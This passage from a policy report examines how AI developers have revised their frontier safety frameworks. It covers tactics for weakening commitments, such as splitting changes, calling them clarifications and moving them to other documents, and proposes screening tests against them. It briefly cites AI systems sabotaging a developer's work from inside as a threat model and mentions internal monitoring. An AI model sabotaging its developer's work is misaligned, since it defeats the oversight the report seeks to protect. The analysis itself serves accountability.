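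| Version | What crosses the threshold | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Upper level: two years of average 2018–2024 growth in effective compute within one year | Lower level: ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels. Upper level: at least ASL-4 security, probably with a similar case |
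| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Company plans for security research, internal monitoring, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports. Stronger protections become a recommendation for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without AI's help | As in 3.0 |
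| 3.4, July 2026 | The same replacement condition, or progress at double both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.1 set the upper level at roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

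Version 2.2 left both levels unchanged but no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The lower level required ASL-3 security, so the revision also weakened the protection that applied once a model could automate an entry-level researcher. Anthropic argued in its changelog that the danger at that level came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, and did not generally depend on stolen weights.

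On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult. Version 3.0, published two weeks later, had no lower level. Anthropic wrote only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with milder consequences.

Version 3.0 also changed what crossing the remaining threshold would mean. Under 2.1, the company had to have at least ASL-4 security. Under 3.0, security of roughly that strength became a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic stated that it could not commit to such recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company did commit to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap at this threshold. The policy describes those as public goals rather than hard commitments. The blogger thezvi argued in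 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move to 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Version 3.1 is harder to classify. Readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning. The second would have been stricter, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so the threshold would probably be reached earlier. But Anthropic also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. If human-led progress slows, that baseline falls and the threshold becomes easier to reach.

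The 81-fold example that Anthropic introduced in 3.1 is far below 1,000, but it isn't a large strengthening because it leaves out improvements made after training. Without those improvements, the estimate in 2.1 comes to about 12-fold a year and a threshold of about 138-fold. The remaining difference means little because the 81-fold figure was only an illustration.

The changelogs for 3.2 and 3.3 list no change to this threshold. Version 3.2 slightly strengthened the checks around it by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

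Version 3.4 raised the bar. The condition on the rate of progress changed as follows:

version 3.1: actual rate ≥ 2 × the rate expected without AI

version 3.4: actual rate ≥ 2 × the higher of (the rate expected without AI, the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI)

Using the higher of the two numbers means this condition can be met later than before but never sooner. Suppose that effective compute grew 9-fold a year when people did nearly all the research, and that people alone could now manage only 3-fold. With AI's help, growth stays at 9-fold. That equals two 3-fold increases in a year, so AI has doubled the rate and the condition in 3.1 is met. Under 3.4, growth would have to reach 81-fold, or two 9-fold increases in a year. The new version also requires that the trend "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas 3.1 required only that it "could".

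Anthropic explained in its changelog that it made this change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It argued that if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, there could be a strong case for expecting steady progress rather than a takeoff. That is a reasonable argument about the threshold's purpose, but the change is still a weakening by this report's definition because the commitment triggers later.

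Raising the threshold also postpones two duties elsewhere in the policy, although the revision did not change the wording of either. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. For such a model, the company must send any heavily redacted risk report to an outside reviewer. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

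Together, the steps from version 2.1 to 3.4 weaken the policy. The lower level is gone, the strongest safeguards are no longer binding, and the rate condition is probably harder to meet. Version 2.1 counted growth in the world's most capable model whatever the cause, while 3.4 also requires that AI plausibly did much of the work. The option of crossing the threshold by replacing the whole research staff is clearer than anything in 3.0, and the risk reports and outside reviews are new, but none of these restores what the lower level required.

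This does not make the sequence a case of splitting. The largest weakening came in version 3.0, a single revision that the company openly called a comprehensive rewrite and that any screening test would have sent to review. A developer trying to avoid review would be unlikely to start with the biggest step. The later steps followed questions about the wording, and the company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 was still current when the company published its August 2026 risk report.

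The case does show how much a reviewer's findings depend on the baseline. A reviewer who compared version 3.4 with 3.3 would see a technical adjustment to one definition, while one who compared it with 2.1 would also see that a binding security standard had become a recommendation.

### What would stop splitting

The simplest defence is a time window. Whoever applies the test adds up all the changes to a commitment over, say, the past year and sends the total to review if it exceeds 25%. The window has to move with the date, because if it followed calendar years, Northlake could raise C1 by 25% on 31 December and by another 25% on 1 January, a 56% change in two days. Even with a moving window, a developer can loosen each commitment by 25% a year and reach 9.77 in the fourth. A three-year window like the EPA's would slow this down far more, and at the time of version 3.4 it would have covered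 the whole history of Anthropic's policy. But with a window of any length, the developer can start again once its earlier changes fall outside the window.

A cumulative ledger lists every weakening of a commitment since the last review, however minor, and its entries do not expire. Whoever applies the test judges each new change together with those already listed. This helps most with changes of wording, which can't be measured as a percentage. If Northlake first promises that outsiders will "normally" test each model under C3, and later that they will normally test each "major" model, the ledger shows both qualifications together.

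The ledger could miss many weakenings if Northlake filled it in from its own changelogs, since Zhu found no sign of a third of weakenings in developers' descriptions. Northlake might also ask for credit when it strengthens something. It could then shorten C2 to 4 months, which would change little if it already tests that often, and use the credit to offset a weakening of C1. The ledger should therefore record strengthenings without subtracting them from the weakenings.

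An anchored baseline needs less record-keeping, because anyone can compare two texts. Its main weakness is that the anchor can move past changes that reviewers haven't examined. Suppose the anchor for the whole framework moves whenever reviewers approve any change to it. Northlake raises C1 to 5 without review, then submits a harmless edit of C4. When reviewers approve that edit, the anchor for C1 moves to 5 as well, so Northlake can raise C1 to 6.25 without review. Repeating this with two more harmless edits would let it raise C1 to 9.77. To prevent this, each commitment needs its own anchor, which moves only when reviewers have examined that commitment.

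A lenient review can still reset an anchor. If reviewers approve a rise in C1 from 4 to 6, a 50% change, the next comparison starts from 6. If they then approve another 50% rise, the trigger is 9, though neither change looked extreme. Reviewers could guard against this by stating, with each approval, how far the commitment has moved since the first published version. But lenient reviewers might approve the change anyway, and no formula can prevent that.

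A fixed outer limit would help here. NEI 96-07 has one for radiation doses. An increase in the calculated dose from an accident counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit (a second condition, based on the NRC's own review guidelines, can be stricter). Each increase shrinks the gap, so later ones have to be smaller, and operators can never reach the limit by small steps alone. If C1 had a ceiling of 8, Northlake could move from 4 to 4.4, then to 4.76, 5.08 and, after four revisions, 5.38 instead of 9.8, even with a rolling baseline. But a regulator sets the nuclear limit, and no regulator has set a ceiling for commitments like C1. If Northlake chose its own, it could choose a high one.

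For numerical commitments, the best of these designs gives each one its own anchor, measures both the rolling and the anchored change, and sends a revision to review if either exceeds the tolerance. Nobody has to guess what the developer intended. Developers that revise their commitments in steps as they learn will face more reviews, though these should be quick if the evidence is good.

Changes to different commitments still need a relatedness test when they depend on each other. Suppose Northlake asks reviewers to approve removing C2, the six-monthly re-evaluation, on the grounds that C1 will catch any large improvement in a model. They agree because the trigger in C1 is 4. Six months later, Northlake raises the trigger to 5. This is a 25% change in both comparisons, so it passes, even though the reviewers agreed to remove C2 because the trigger was 4.

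Reviewers could name in each approval the commitments it relies on, and any later weakening of those commitments would then go to review, whatever its size. Here, that would mean adding one line about C1 to the decision on C2. This would be easier than asking a general question such as "are these changes related?", which would leave Northlake room to argue that they were not. The method fails if reviewers overlook the connection, which is more likely when a framework is long and intricate.

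## Calling a substantive change a clarification

Splitting a change takes several revisions, but a developer with a persuasive label needs only one. Under the simple test, Northlake can rewrite a commitment, call the edit a clarification and put it into effect the same day.

Developers are often right to call a change a clarification. They leave many terms in their frameworks loosely defined, and readers benefit when they explain those terms. If every explanation went to review, developers would explain less. A test therefore needs a definition of clarification that doesn't depend on what the developer calls the change.

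### Same cases, same answers

A revision is a clarification if it leaves the answer unchanged in every case that the old text settled. A case is a set of facts, such as who did what to which model and when. The answer is whether the developer has broken its commitment on those facts, and it can be yes, no or unclear. For a commitment with old text O and new text N:

N clarifies O if N(c) = O(c) for every case c in which O(c) is yes or no

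The new text may settle the unclear cases in either direction.

The test depends on whether the developer broke the commitment, not on what it would probably do. Suppose Northlake changes C2 from "will re-evaluate every 6 months" to "aims to re-evaluate every 6 months". It might re-evaluate on the same dates under either wording. But if it tries to meet a deadline and misses, it has broken the old commitment and kept the new one, so the edit is not a clarification.

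The facts also have to be stated in ordinary words, because a developer can redefine its own terms. C4 requires Northlake to protect model weights from every employee without authorised access. Suppose the framework's glossary defines authorised access as access that the security team has approved in writing for a named employee. Without changing the sentence that contains C4, Northlake changes the definition to access that an employee's role or account permits, and lists the edit as "clarified the meaning of authorised access".

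Both versions require Northlake to protect the weights from employees without authorised access, so asking whether it must do so won't reveal the change. The reviewer should ask about an engineer who maintains the servers. Her administrator account can open every file, but the security team never approved her to handle the weights. If nothing would stop her from copying them, Northlake has broken C4 under the old definition but complied with it under the new one. One such case is enough to show that the edit weakens C4.

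OpenAI made a change of this type in 2025, when it added a footnote to its framework. Under the footnote, models derived from one that had not reached the High threshold, including compressed and fine-tuned copies, would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu coded the footnote as a silent weakening because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned it. Someone who checked only the main text would have missed it, so a reviewer has to check how each changed definition or footnote affects every commitment that depends on it.

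### When the old text was unclear

C4 also contains the word "employee". Some people working in Northlake's offices are contractors paid by an agency, and the framework has never made clear whether they count as employees. Northlake now defines an employee as someone on its own payroll. This is a clarification by the definition above, because the contractors' status was unclear before. But Northlake has chosen the reading that requires less of it, even though contractors can copy files as easily as anyone else.

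Northlake could reasonably reply that it wrote the sentence and never had contractors in mind. Stating either reading also makes the framework more precise. But outsiders could see only the text, and some may have relied on the broader reading.

One response is to give unclear text its strictest reasonable meaning, as courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. The payroll definition would then count as a weakening. But a developer that tried to define its terms precisely would face a review it could have avoided by leaving them undefined. Another response is to look at the developer's past practice. If Northlake had always applied the same controls to contractors as to employees, its practice had arguably settled the case. Outsiders usually can't see that practice, though, so the evidence would come mainly from Northlake.

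A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. The developer states the competing readings and says which one it has chosen. If it has chosen the looser reading, the change goes to review even though it is a clarification. Reviewers can approve it quickly if the developer shows that it had always understood the commitment that way.

Anthropic's version 3.1 would have gone to review under this rule, because the company chose the looser reading of "two years of progress in one". It was open about the choice, so writing down both readings would have been almost no burden. A developer could still avoid the question by keeping its terms vague.

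### How developers have described looser text

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) committed the company to discussing possible improvements to the framework every six months. The 2026 version commits it to doing so at least every twelve months. Its changelog describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

The explanation is accurate but incomplete. The EU Code and California's SB 53 both call for an assessment or review about once a year. But a company that held the discussion every six months already met both, so neither required the change. "Align" here meant reducing the frequency to the legal minimum, which a reader could not tell from the changelog. Zhu first coded the change as announced, then moved it to partially announced because "adjusting" does not show whether the frequency rose or fell.

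Comparing the two versions shows what lay behind four of the changelog's six lines:

| Microsoft's description | 2025 text | 2026 text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the update cadence | Discuss improvements every 6 months | At least every 12 months | Looser |
| Adjusting the cadence of repeat deeper assessments | At least every 6 months | When a deployed model's risk profile changes materially | Mostly looser |
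| Aligning scope with regulations | Models built for or expected to have frontier capabilities, or trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models that frontier AI laws cover | Mixed |
| Other edits "for clarity and transparency" | Automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, as appropriate | No mention of it | Looser |

The deeper assessments determine whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Microsoft kept a lighter check of each model at least every six months, which limits the effect of dropping the fixed interval. The new scope probably covers more models by size, because EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. But the company no longer promises to check a model merely because it expects the model to have frontier capabilities.

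The last row comes closest to the tactic in this section. None of the other five lines in the changelog concerns monitoring, so only the line about clarity could cover the deleted sentence. That sentence was already weak, since Microsoft had promised the monitoring only "as appropriate", and a company rewriting the whole passage could easily lose it by accident. The revision also added safeguards, including a check after the later stages of training and two new categories of risk. A reader can't tell from the word "clarity" which kind of edit to expect.

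Meta changed its framework without describing the change. Meta (2025) applied the framework to forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Zhu found that by 28 March 2025 the company had replaced the file with another, also labelled version 1.1, that omitted the words "match or". The framework therefore no longer covered a model exactly as capable as the best on the market.

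The replacement also changed the condition for withholding a release. In one sentence of the original file, Meta promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. The new file refers to a threat scenario instead. A scenario in Meta's framework covers only part of the path to a catastrophe, so this edit probably made the promise stricter. It may also have been a correction, because a table in the original file already used the newer wording. Both edits were in one unlabelled replacement, and they seem to have opposite effects on how strict the policy is.

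Meta called its next version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the "second iteration", which leaves the replaced file out of the count. A test that runs only when a developer issues a new version number would never have run on the March edits. The test should run whenever the file changes. Zhu stored a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes with any edit. A regulator could do the same and check the developer's page every day.

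Nine files in Zhu's collection changed while their labels stayed the same, and only Meta's changed materially. Most of the others had fixes such as a repaired link or a corrected surname, which a reviewer could dismiss in minutes.

### The safety level Anthropic had promised to define

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would have the next set of rules before it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, pointed out that Anthropic had dropped the promise and that the policy's version history did not explicitly mention this.

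An Anthropic spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The spokesperson said that, under an October 2024 revision, the levels stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards and the company no longer had to define the next level in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the level, and that the policy did not describe these in detail.

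The word "quietly" in the newsletter's article was too strong, and the newsletter corrected the article to acknowledge that a redline linked from the same page discussed the change. One reader commented that Anthropic had replaced the promise with a commitment to revisit its thresholds after reaching a new level, and had recorded this in its changelog.

People also disputed whether Anthropic had broken the old promise. A commenter on the forum copy of Obsolete's article noted that the company had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without deciding that the model needed them. On that view, it had not yet "reached" ASL-3, and it was unclear how the 2023 text applied to Claude Opus 4.

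A reviewer can apply the definition of clarification without settling that dispute. The reviewer can consider a model that plainly reaches ASL-3, released when the company has thresholds for ASL-4 but no warning-sign tests. Releasing that model would have broken Anthropic's 2023 promise but complied with its 2025 policy, so the change was substantive. Anthropic didn't call the change a clarification, but it illustrates how a company can change what a term means so that an older promise no longer applies to anything.

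### Two cases where the description affected review

In the nuclear and aviation industries, the way a company described a change has affected how much review it received.

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at San Onofre, a nuclear plant it operated in California. A steam generator is a large vessel in which hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. Edison treated the new units as close to like-for-like replacements and concluded, under the 50.59 rule, that their design did not need a licence amendment.

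The new generators fitted the same space and did the same job, but each had 377 more tubes than the old ones and lacked the old design's central support. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found that many tubes had worn down by vibrating against one another. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison closed the plant in 2013.

The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's 50.59 work. That does not prove that a licence review would have prevented the failure, because the manufacturer had used a computer model that underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, and reviewers might have accepted it too. Still, "like-for-like" described what the generators were for, while safety depended on whether they would behave like the old ones at full power.

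Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. According to material from a 2013 meeting, published in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and more pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, while still calling it MCAS inside the company.

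The description had some basis, since both functions automatically adjust the same surface on the tail. But Boeing later allowed MCAS to move that surface about four times as far as first planned. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react were more direct causes than the description. But the description made it easier for people outside the company to overlook how much MCAS had changed.

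Outsiders learned about the 2013 discussion only because Congress investigated after the crashes. Whoever applies a screening test will not have the minutes of such a meeting.

### A closed list of clerical changes

A screening test could treat every edit as substantive unless it appears on a short list of clerical changes, so that the developer doesn't choose the label. US nuclear regulation has a list with a similar purpose in *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* (10 CFR 53.1565). The list applies to a plant's quality assurance programme, the document in which an operator explains how it checks its own safety-related work.

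An operator may change the programme without prior approval if the change does not reduce the commitments that the NRC accepted. The baseline is therefore anchored. A change that does reduce a commitment has to wait until the NRC accepts it in a letter or until 60 days have passed, whichever comes first. The rule then lists changes that do not count as reductions:

- administrative improvements, clarifications, and corrections of spelling, punctuation or other editorial matters
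- adopting a more recent quality standard that the NRC has approved
- using an exception that the NRC has already approved, if the reasons for it apply to the plant
- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that clearly show the position's function
- replacing detailed organisation charts with generic ones, or with descriptions
- deleting text that repeats standards the operator has already committed to follow
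- reorganising staff, if those who do quality work keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule

Copying this list into a test for AI frameworks would not solve the problem, because the list includes "clarifications" and the rule does not define the word. The list is also open-ended, so an operator may make an unlisted change without approval if the operator judges that it doesn't reduce a commitment. For AI frameworks, any change not on the list should go to review.

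Switching to a generic job title can look like a clerical edit but hide a real change. Suppose C6 names "the Chief Safety Officer, who reports to the board" as the person who verifies safeguards before a release. Northlake replaces this with "the senior safety lead". The new title describes the same function, so the edit seems to fit the list. A month later, Northlake gives that title to a manager who reports to the head of product launches, so the person verifying the safeguards now answers to the person who wants to ship the model. Nobody applies the test, because the framework's text does not change on that day.

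The last item in the nuclear rule guards against this by barring operators from using the exemption for a reorganisation that takes away quality staff's independence. A test based only on public text has no equivalent safeguard. Northlake should therefore be able to treat a title change as clerical only if the sentence still states the post's reporting line and powers. Google DeepMind kept less detail than that when it replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", a change that Zhu coded as a weakening.

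A closed list for AI frameworks could be shorter than the nuclear one. It could cover only version numbers and dates, page numbers and cross-references, repaired links, formatting, and spelling corrections where the old spelling was not a word. That last condition would allow a correction to Microsoft's first framework, which promised to keep risk at "lor medium", an obvious misprint of "low or medium". It would exclude the change from "i.e." to "e.g." in Meta's unlabelled replacement, which looks just as trivial but turns a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu judged that edit immaterial, but a reviewer should decide.

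The redline of Anthropic's version 3.1 gives an idea of how many unnecessary reviews the closed list would cause. It has 15 marked passages, of which Zhu classed six as editorial. Three of those six (the version number, the date and the changelog entry) are on the closed list and would skip review. The other three, two one-word insertions and a sentence giving a permission, would be reviewed along with the nine passages that produced the material changes. That makes three unnecessary checks out of twelve, which is tolerable.

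A full rewrite would burden reviewers much more. In the 12 pairs of versions that Zhu traced, 230 of 710 entries were weakenings. If the developers had reworded all the other commitments at least slightly, a closed list would have sent all 710 entries to review, with about two harmless entries for each weakening. The true number would be lower because some commitments did not change, but reviewers would still need a way to put the dangerous changes first.

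### Labelling each change with its direction

Many US nuclear plants faced this sorting problem when they converted their technical specifications to a standard format, mostly in the 1990s. A conversion could alter hundreds of requirements. Operators labelled each difference between the old and new text as administrative, more restrictive, less restrictive or relocated, and gave a justification. The NRC reviewed each conversion as a licence amendment, so the labels helped its staff decide where to look hardest but did not exempt any change from review.

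Northlake could label its own changes in the same way, replacing "adjusting the update cadence" with "less restrictive: from 6 months to 12". "Adjusting" is too vague to be proven wrong, but anyone with both texts could show that a change labelled "administrative" was a weakening. It is uncertain whether California's ban on misleading statements would cover a false label, so a rule that requires labels should specify that the ban covers false ones.

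Zhu found 54 changes that were more restrictive in some ways and less restrictive in others, and counted them as weakenings. A screening test should do the same. It also needs a rule for labeling new sentences. A new duty makes a framework more restrictive, but a new permission, such as letting Northlake relax a safeguard when a competitor does, makes it less restrictive even though it adds text.

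Readers also need both versions to check a label. In June 2026, according to Zhu, Anthropic's changelog for its separate compliance framework listed a threshold revision, made partly to "clarify how the threshold is operationalized", as well as "minor terminology changes". The company had withdrawn the earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so readers could not check either description there. A developer that wants its labels believed should keep every version online.

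### Running the same cases through both texts

Once Northlake has labelled its changes, the reviewers' hardest job is checking the ones it calls neutral. They can do this by writing concrete cases and deciding each one under both the old text and the new, much as programmers rerun the same tests after every change to a program.

The full revision of C4 redefines authorised access as whatever an employee's role or account permits, and employees as people on Northlake's payroll. In each case below, nothing would stop the person from copying the model weights, and the question is whether Northlake has broken C4.

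| Person | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| An accountant with no account on the servers | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher with written approval and a working account | No | No |
| A server engineer whose account opens every file, without approval | Yes | No |
| A researcher who has changed teams and lost her approval, but whose account still works | Yes | No |
| An agency contractor with a working account but no approval | Unclear | No |

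The cases of the engineer and the researcher who changed teams show that the revision weakens the commitment, because the old text settled both cases and the new text reverses the answers. The contractor's case shows that Northlake also resolved an ambiguity in its own favour. The accountant and the approved researcher get the same answers under both texts, which makes them useful as controls. A reader who gets either of them wrong has probably misunderstood the commitment.

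A genuine clarification would pass the test. If Northlake had only added that written approval includes approval by email, the first four answers would have stayed the same, the contractor's would have remained unclear, and the edit could have taken effect immediately.

If Northlake chose the test cases, it could submit the accountant and the approved researcher and report that nothing had changed. If a regulator published a permanent set, Northlake could write a definition that gave the right answers on those cases and loosened the policy in all others. A better arrangement is a published core set, so that developers know what kind of question to expect, plus a few cases that reviewers write after seeing the revision. For each redefined term, the reviewers should look for people or models that the old definition covered and the new one does not.

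One reversed answer proves that a change is substantive, but five matching answers show only that nobody has found a difference yet. The method also relies on readers agreeing about what a text requires. Zhu's coders agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed, which is mildly encouraging, though all of them except Zhu were language models.

Running cases through an entire framework would take too long. The longest framework Zhu traced had 73 commitments, so five cases for each would mean 365 cases and 730 answers. The exercise is manageable if it covers only commitments that changed or that use a changed definition. For the five material changes in Anthropic's version 3.1, it would take 25 cases and 50 answers. Changes that the developer labels less restrictive don't need the exercise because they go to review anyway.

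## Moving commitments out of the public framework

A developer that relabels a weakening still leaves the weaker text in its framework, where readers can compare it with the old text. The developer can avoid that comparison by moving the commitment into a document the test does not cover.

Relocation moves a commitment out of the framework's binding text, either into another document or into a non-binding part of the framework. Removal leaves no version of the commitment anywhere. Incorporation by reference keeps the duty in the framework and points to another document for the details. For example, Northlake would be incorporating by reference if it kept C3, its promise to have outsiders test each model before release, and added that the testers will use the methods in its Evaluation Standard.

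If Northlake's framework refers to a document that Northlake can rewrite freely, the reference can have the same effect as moving a commitment out of the framework. Under US federal rules, an agency that writes an industry standard into a regulation by reference adopts one edition and must amend the regulation to adopt a later one. Northlake could likewise name version 2 of its Evaluation Standard in the framework, so that switching to version 3 would count as a revision of the framework.

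The simple test would send a deletion of C3 to review, but Northlake can get the same result in two steps. It first moves the wording of C3, unchanged, into the Evaluation Standard. In the framework, Northlake now promises only to test models "in accordance with" that standard, and the changelog lists the edit as a reorganisation. This edit alone does not weaken any of Northlake's promises. A month later, Northlake edits the standard so that outsiders test only its flagship models. Nobody applies the test to this second edit, because the framework has not changed.

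### Where C3 could go

| Destination | Can outsiders read C3? | Does it still bind Northlake? | Who can change it next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document, such as a staff manual | No | Only as an instruction to staff | The manager in charge of the manual |
| Companion document with its own revision rules | Yes, while Northlake keeps it online | Yes, if that document is binding | Whoever its rules name, such as the legal department |
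| Section of recommendations or goals | Yes | No | Whoever maintains the section |

Commitments are hardest to trace when they move to an internal document. If C3 disappears from the framework and Northlake says that its staff manual still requires outside testing, nobody outside the company can tell whether this is true. Zhu found only eight relocations in the 12 pairs of versions, six of which were silent on the strict reading. The true number may be higher, because Zhu would have counted a commitment that survives only in an internal manual as removed. Eight of the nine companion documents that Zhu listed are Anthropic's, so the count is weak evidence about other developers.

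If C3 moves to a companion document, outsiders can still read it, but they have to know where to look. The companion document may also have looser revision rules than the framework. A test can most easily handle a move to a list of recommendations or goals, at least when the list is in the framework itself. Changing "Northlake will have outsiders test each model" to "developers should have outsiders test each model" weakens the commitment, and anyone comparing the two texts can see it.

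### Anthropic's security audits

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to developing plans for auditing its security programme and sharing the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, a sample-based check that its controls worked, and regular testing by renowned red-teamers, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

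Version 3.0 has no such passage. The closest surviving text Zhu found is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document that the company publishes to meet its legal duties. There, Anthropic states that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed" and mentions penetration tests and third-party risk assessments. Zhu first coded the passage as "removed", but changed the code to "relocated" after language models pointed to the companion document in all three later coding runs.

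The new text is less specific about who does the testing and what they test. A routine penetration test by any outside firm would satisfy it but would fall well short of the old description. The new text is firmer in one respect, because a plain statement of current practice is stronger than "develop plans" or "we expect". A change that weakens a commitment in one way and strengthens it in another still counts as a weakening.

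In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic mentioned the Frontier Compliance Framework as its way of meeting transparency laws but didn't connect it to the audits, so the announcement didn't help readers find the passage.

The passage also may not have moved at all. Anthropic published the first version of the compliance framework in December 2025, two months before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the changelog for the framework's three later versions lists no change to the security section. If the changelog is complete, the framework contained the looser sentence from the start, and Anthropic deleted the stricter passage from its policy. Only the framework's earlier versions could settle this, and Anthropic has withdrawn them, though it keeps every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy on its website.

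The move may have given the audit text more legal force, though. Anthropic said in a December 2025 post that the Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, so the looser sentence is probably enforceable, which the stricter passage never was. Anthropic must also publish any material modification with a justification, which partly supports its claim in the same post that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But the act does not require a developer to keep the old text online for comparison.

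The voluntary policy also influences the legal document. Anthropic raised its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.4 of the policy. Sixteen days later, in July 2026, it revised the matching threshold in the compliance framework and gave alignment with version 3.4 as the reason. A regulator who screened only the compliance framework would have seen the change after Anthropic had adopted it in the voluntary policy.

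### Commitments that became recommendations and goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a table whose three columns list capability thresholds, the company's own plans, and its recommendations to the industry. The strongest safeguards now appear in the recommendations column.

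How much changed depends on how firm the old commitments were. GovAI noted that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. On this reading, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. A test should still send such a change to review, because the default matters when nobody is sure what competitors are doing.

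The second column is harder to interpret. For the threshold on automated AI research, it lists things that Anthropic "will" do, such as keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of problems. But according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and from related documents. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, so some of the actions listed with "will" may only be goals.

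Anthropic can change the roadmap without revising the policy. The roadmap's update log has twelve entries from April to October 2026, and at least three of them loosen a goal:

- In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its long-shot security research from 15 May to 30 September, to free people for more urgent security work.
- In July, it changed when it would update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should behave.
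- In October, it retired its goal on upholding that constitution, which had included checking samples of training data against the document. Anthropic explained that these checks had found nothing its other reviews had missed.

Anthropic described the July change as having "clarified the language". It had planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but will now do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the updated constitution. If Anthropic rewrote the constitution internally in January and deployed the first model trained on it in June, the public text would be due by April under the old wording and by September under the new wording. Because the new wording allows a later update, the edit is a weakening under this report's definition of a clarification. There is a sensible reason for the change, since the public learns little about the models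 they use from a constitution that has not shaped any deployed model.

The roadmap is nevertheless easier to follow than the compliance framework. Anthropic dates each change, usually gives a reason, and keeps an archive of old goals. Its policy also requires its regular risk reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. The public copy has redactions, but all full-time employees can read the complete version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both the recommendations and the roadmap.

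### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework next to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The two overlap a good deal:

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
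| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with SB 53, the EU Code and similar rules |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
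| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none yet for manipulation |
| Consequence of the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No consequence specific to the tier; no deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | If OpenAI deems it warranted, "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" seek it |

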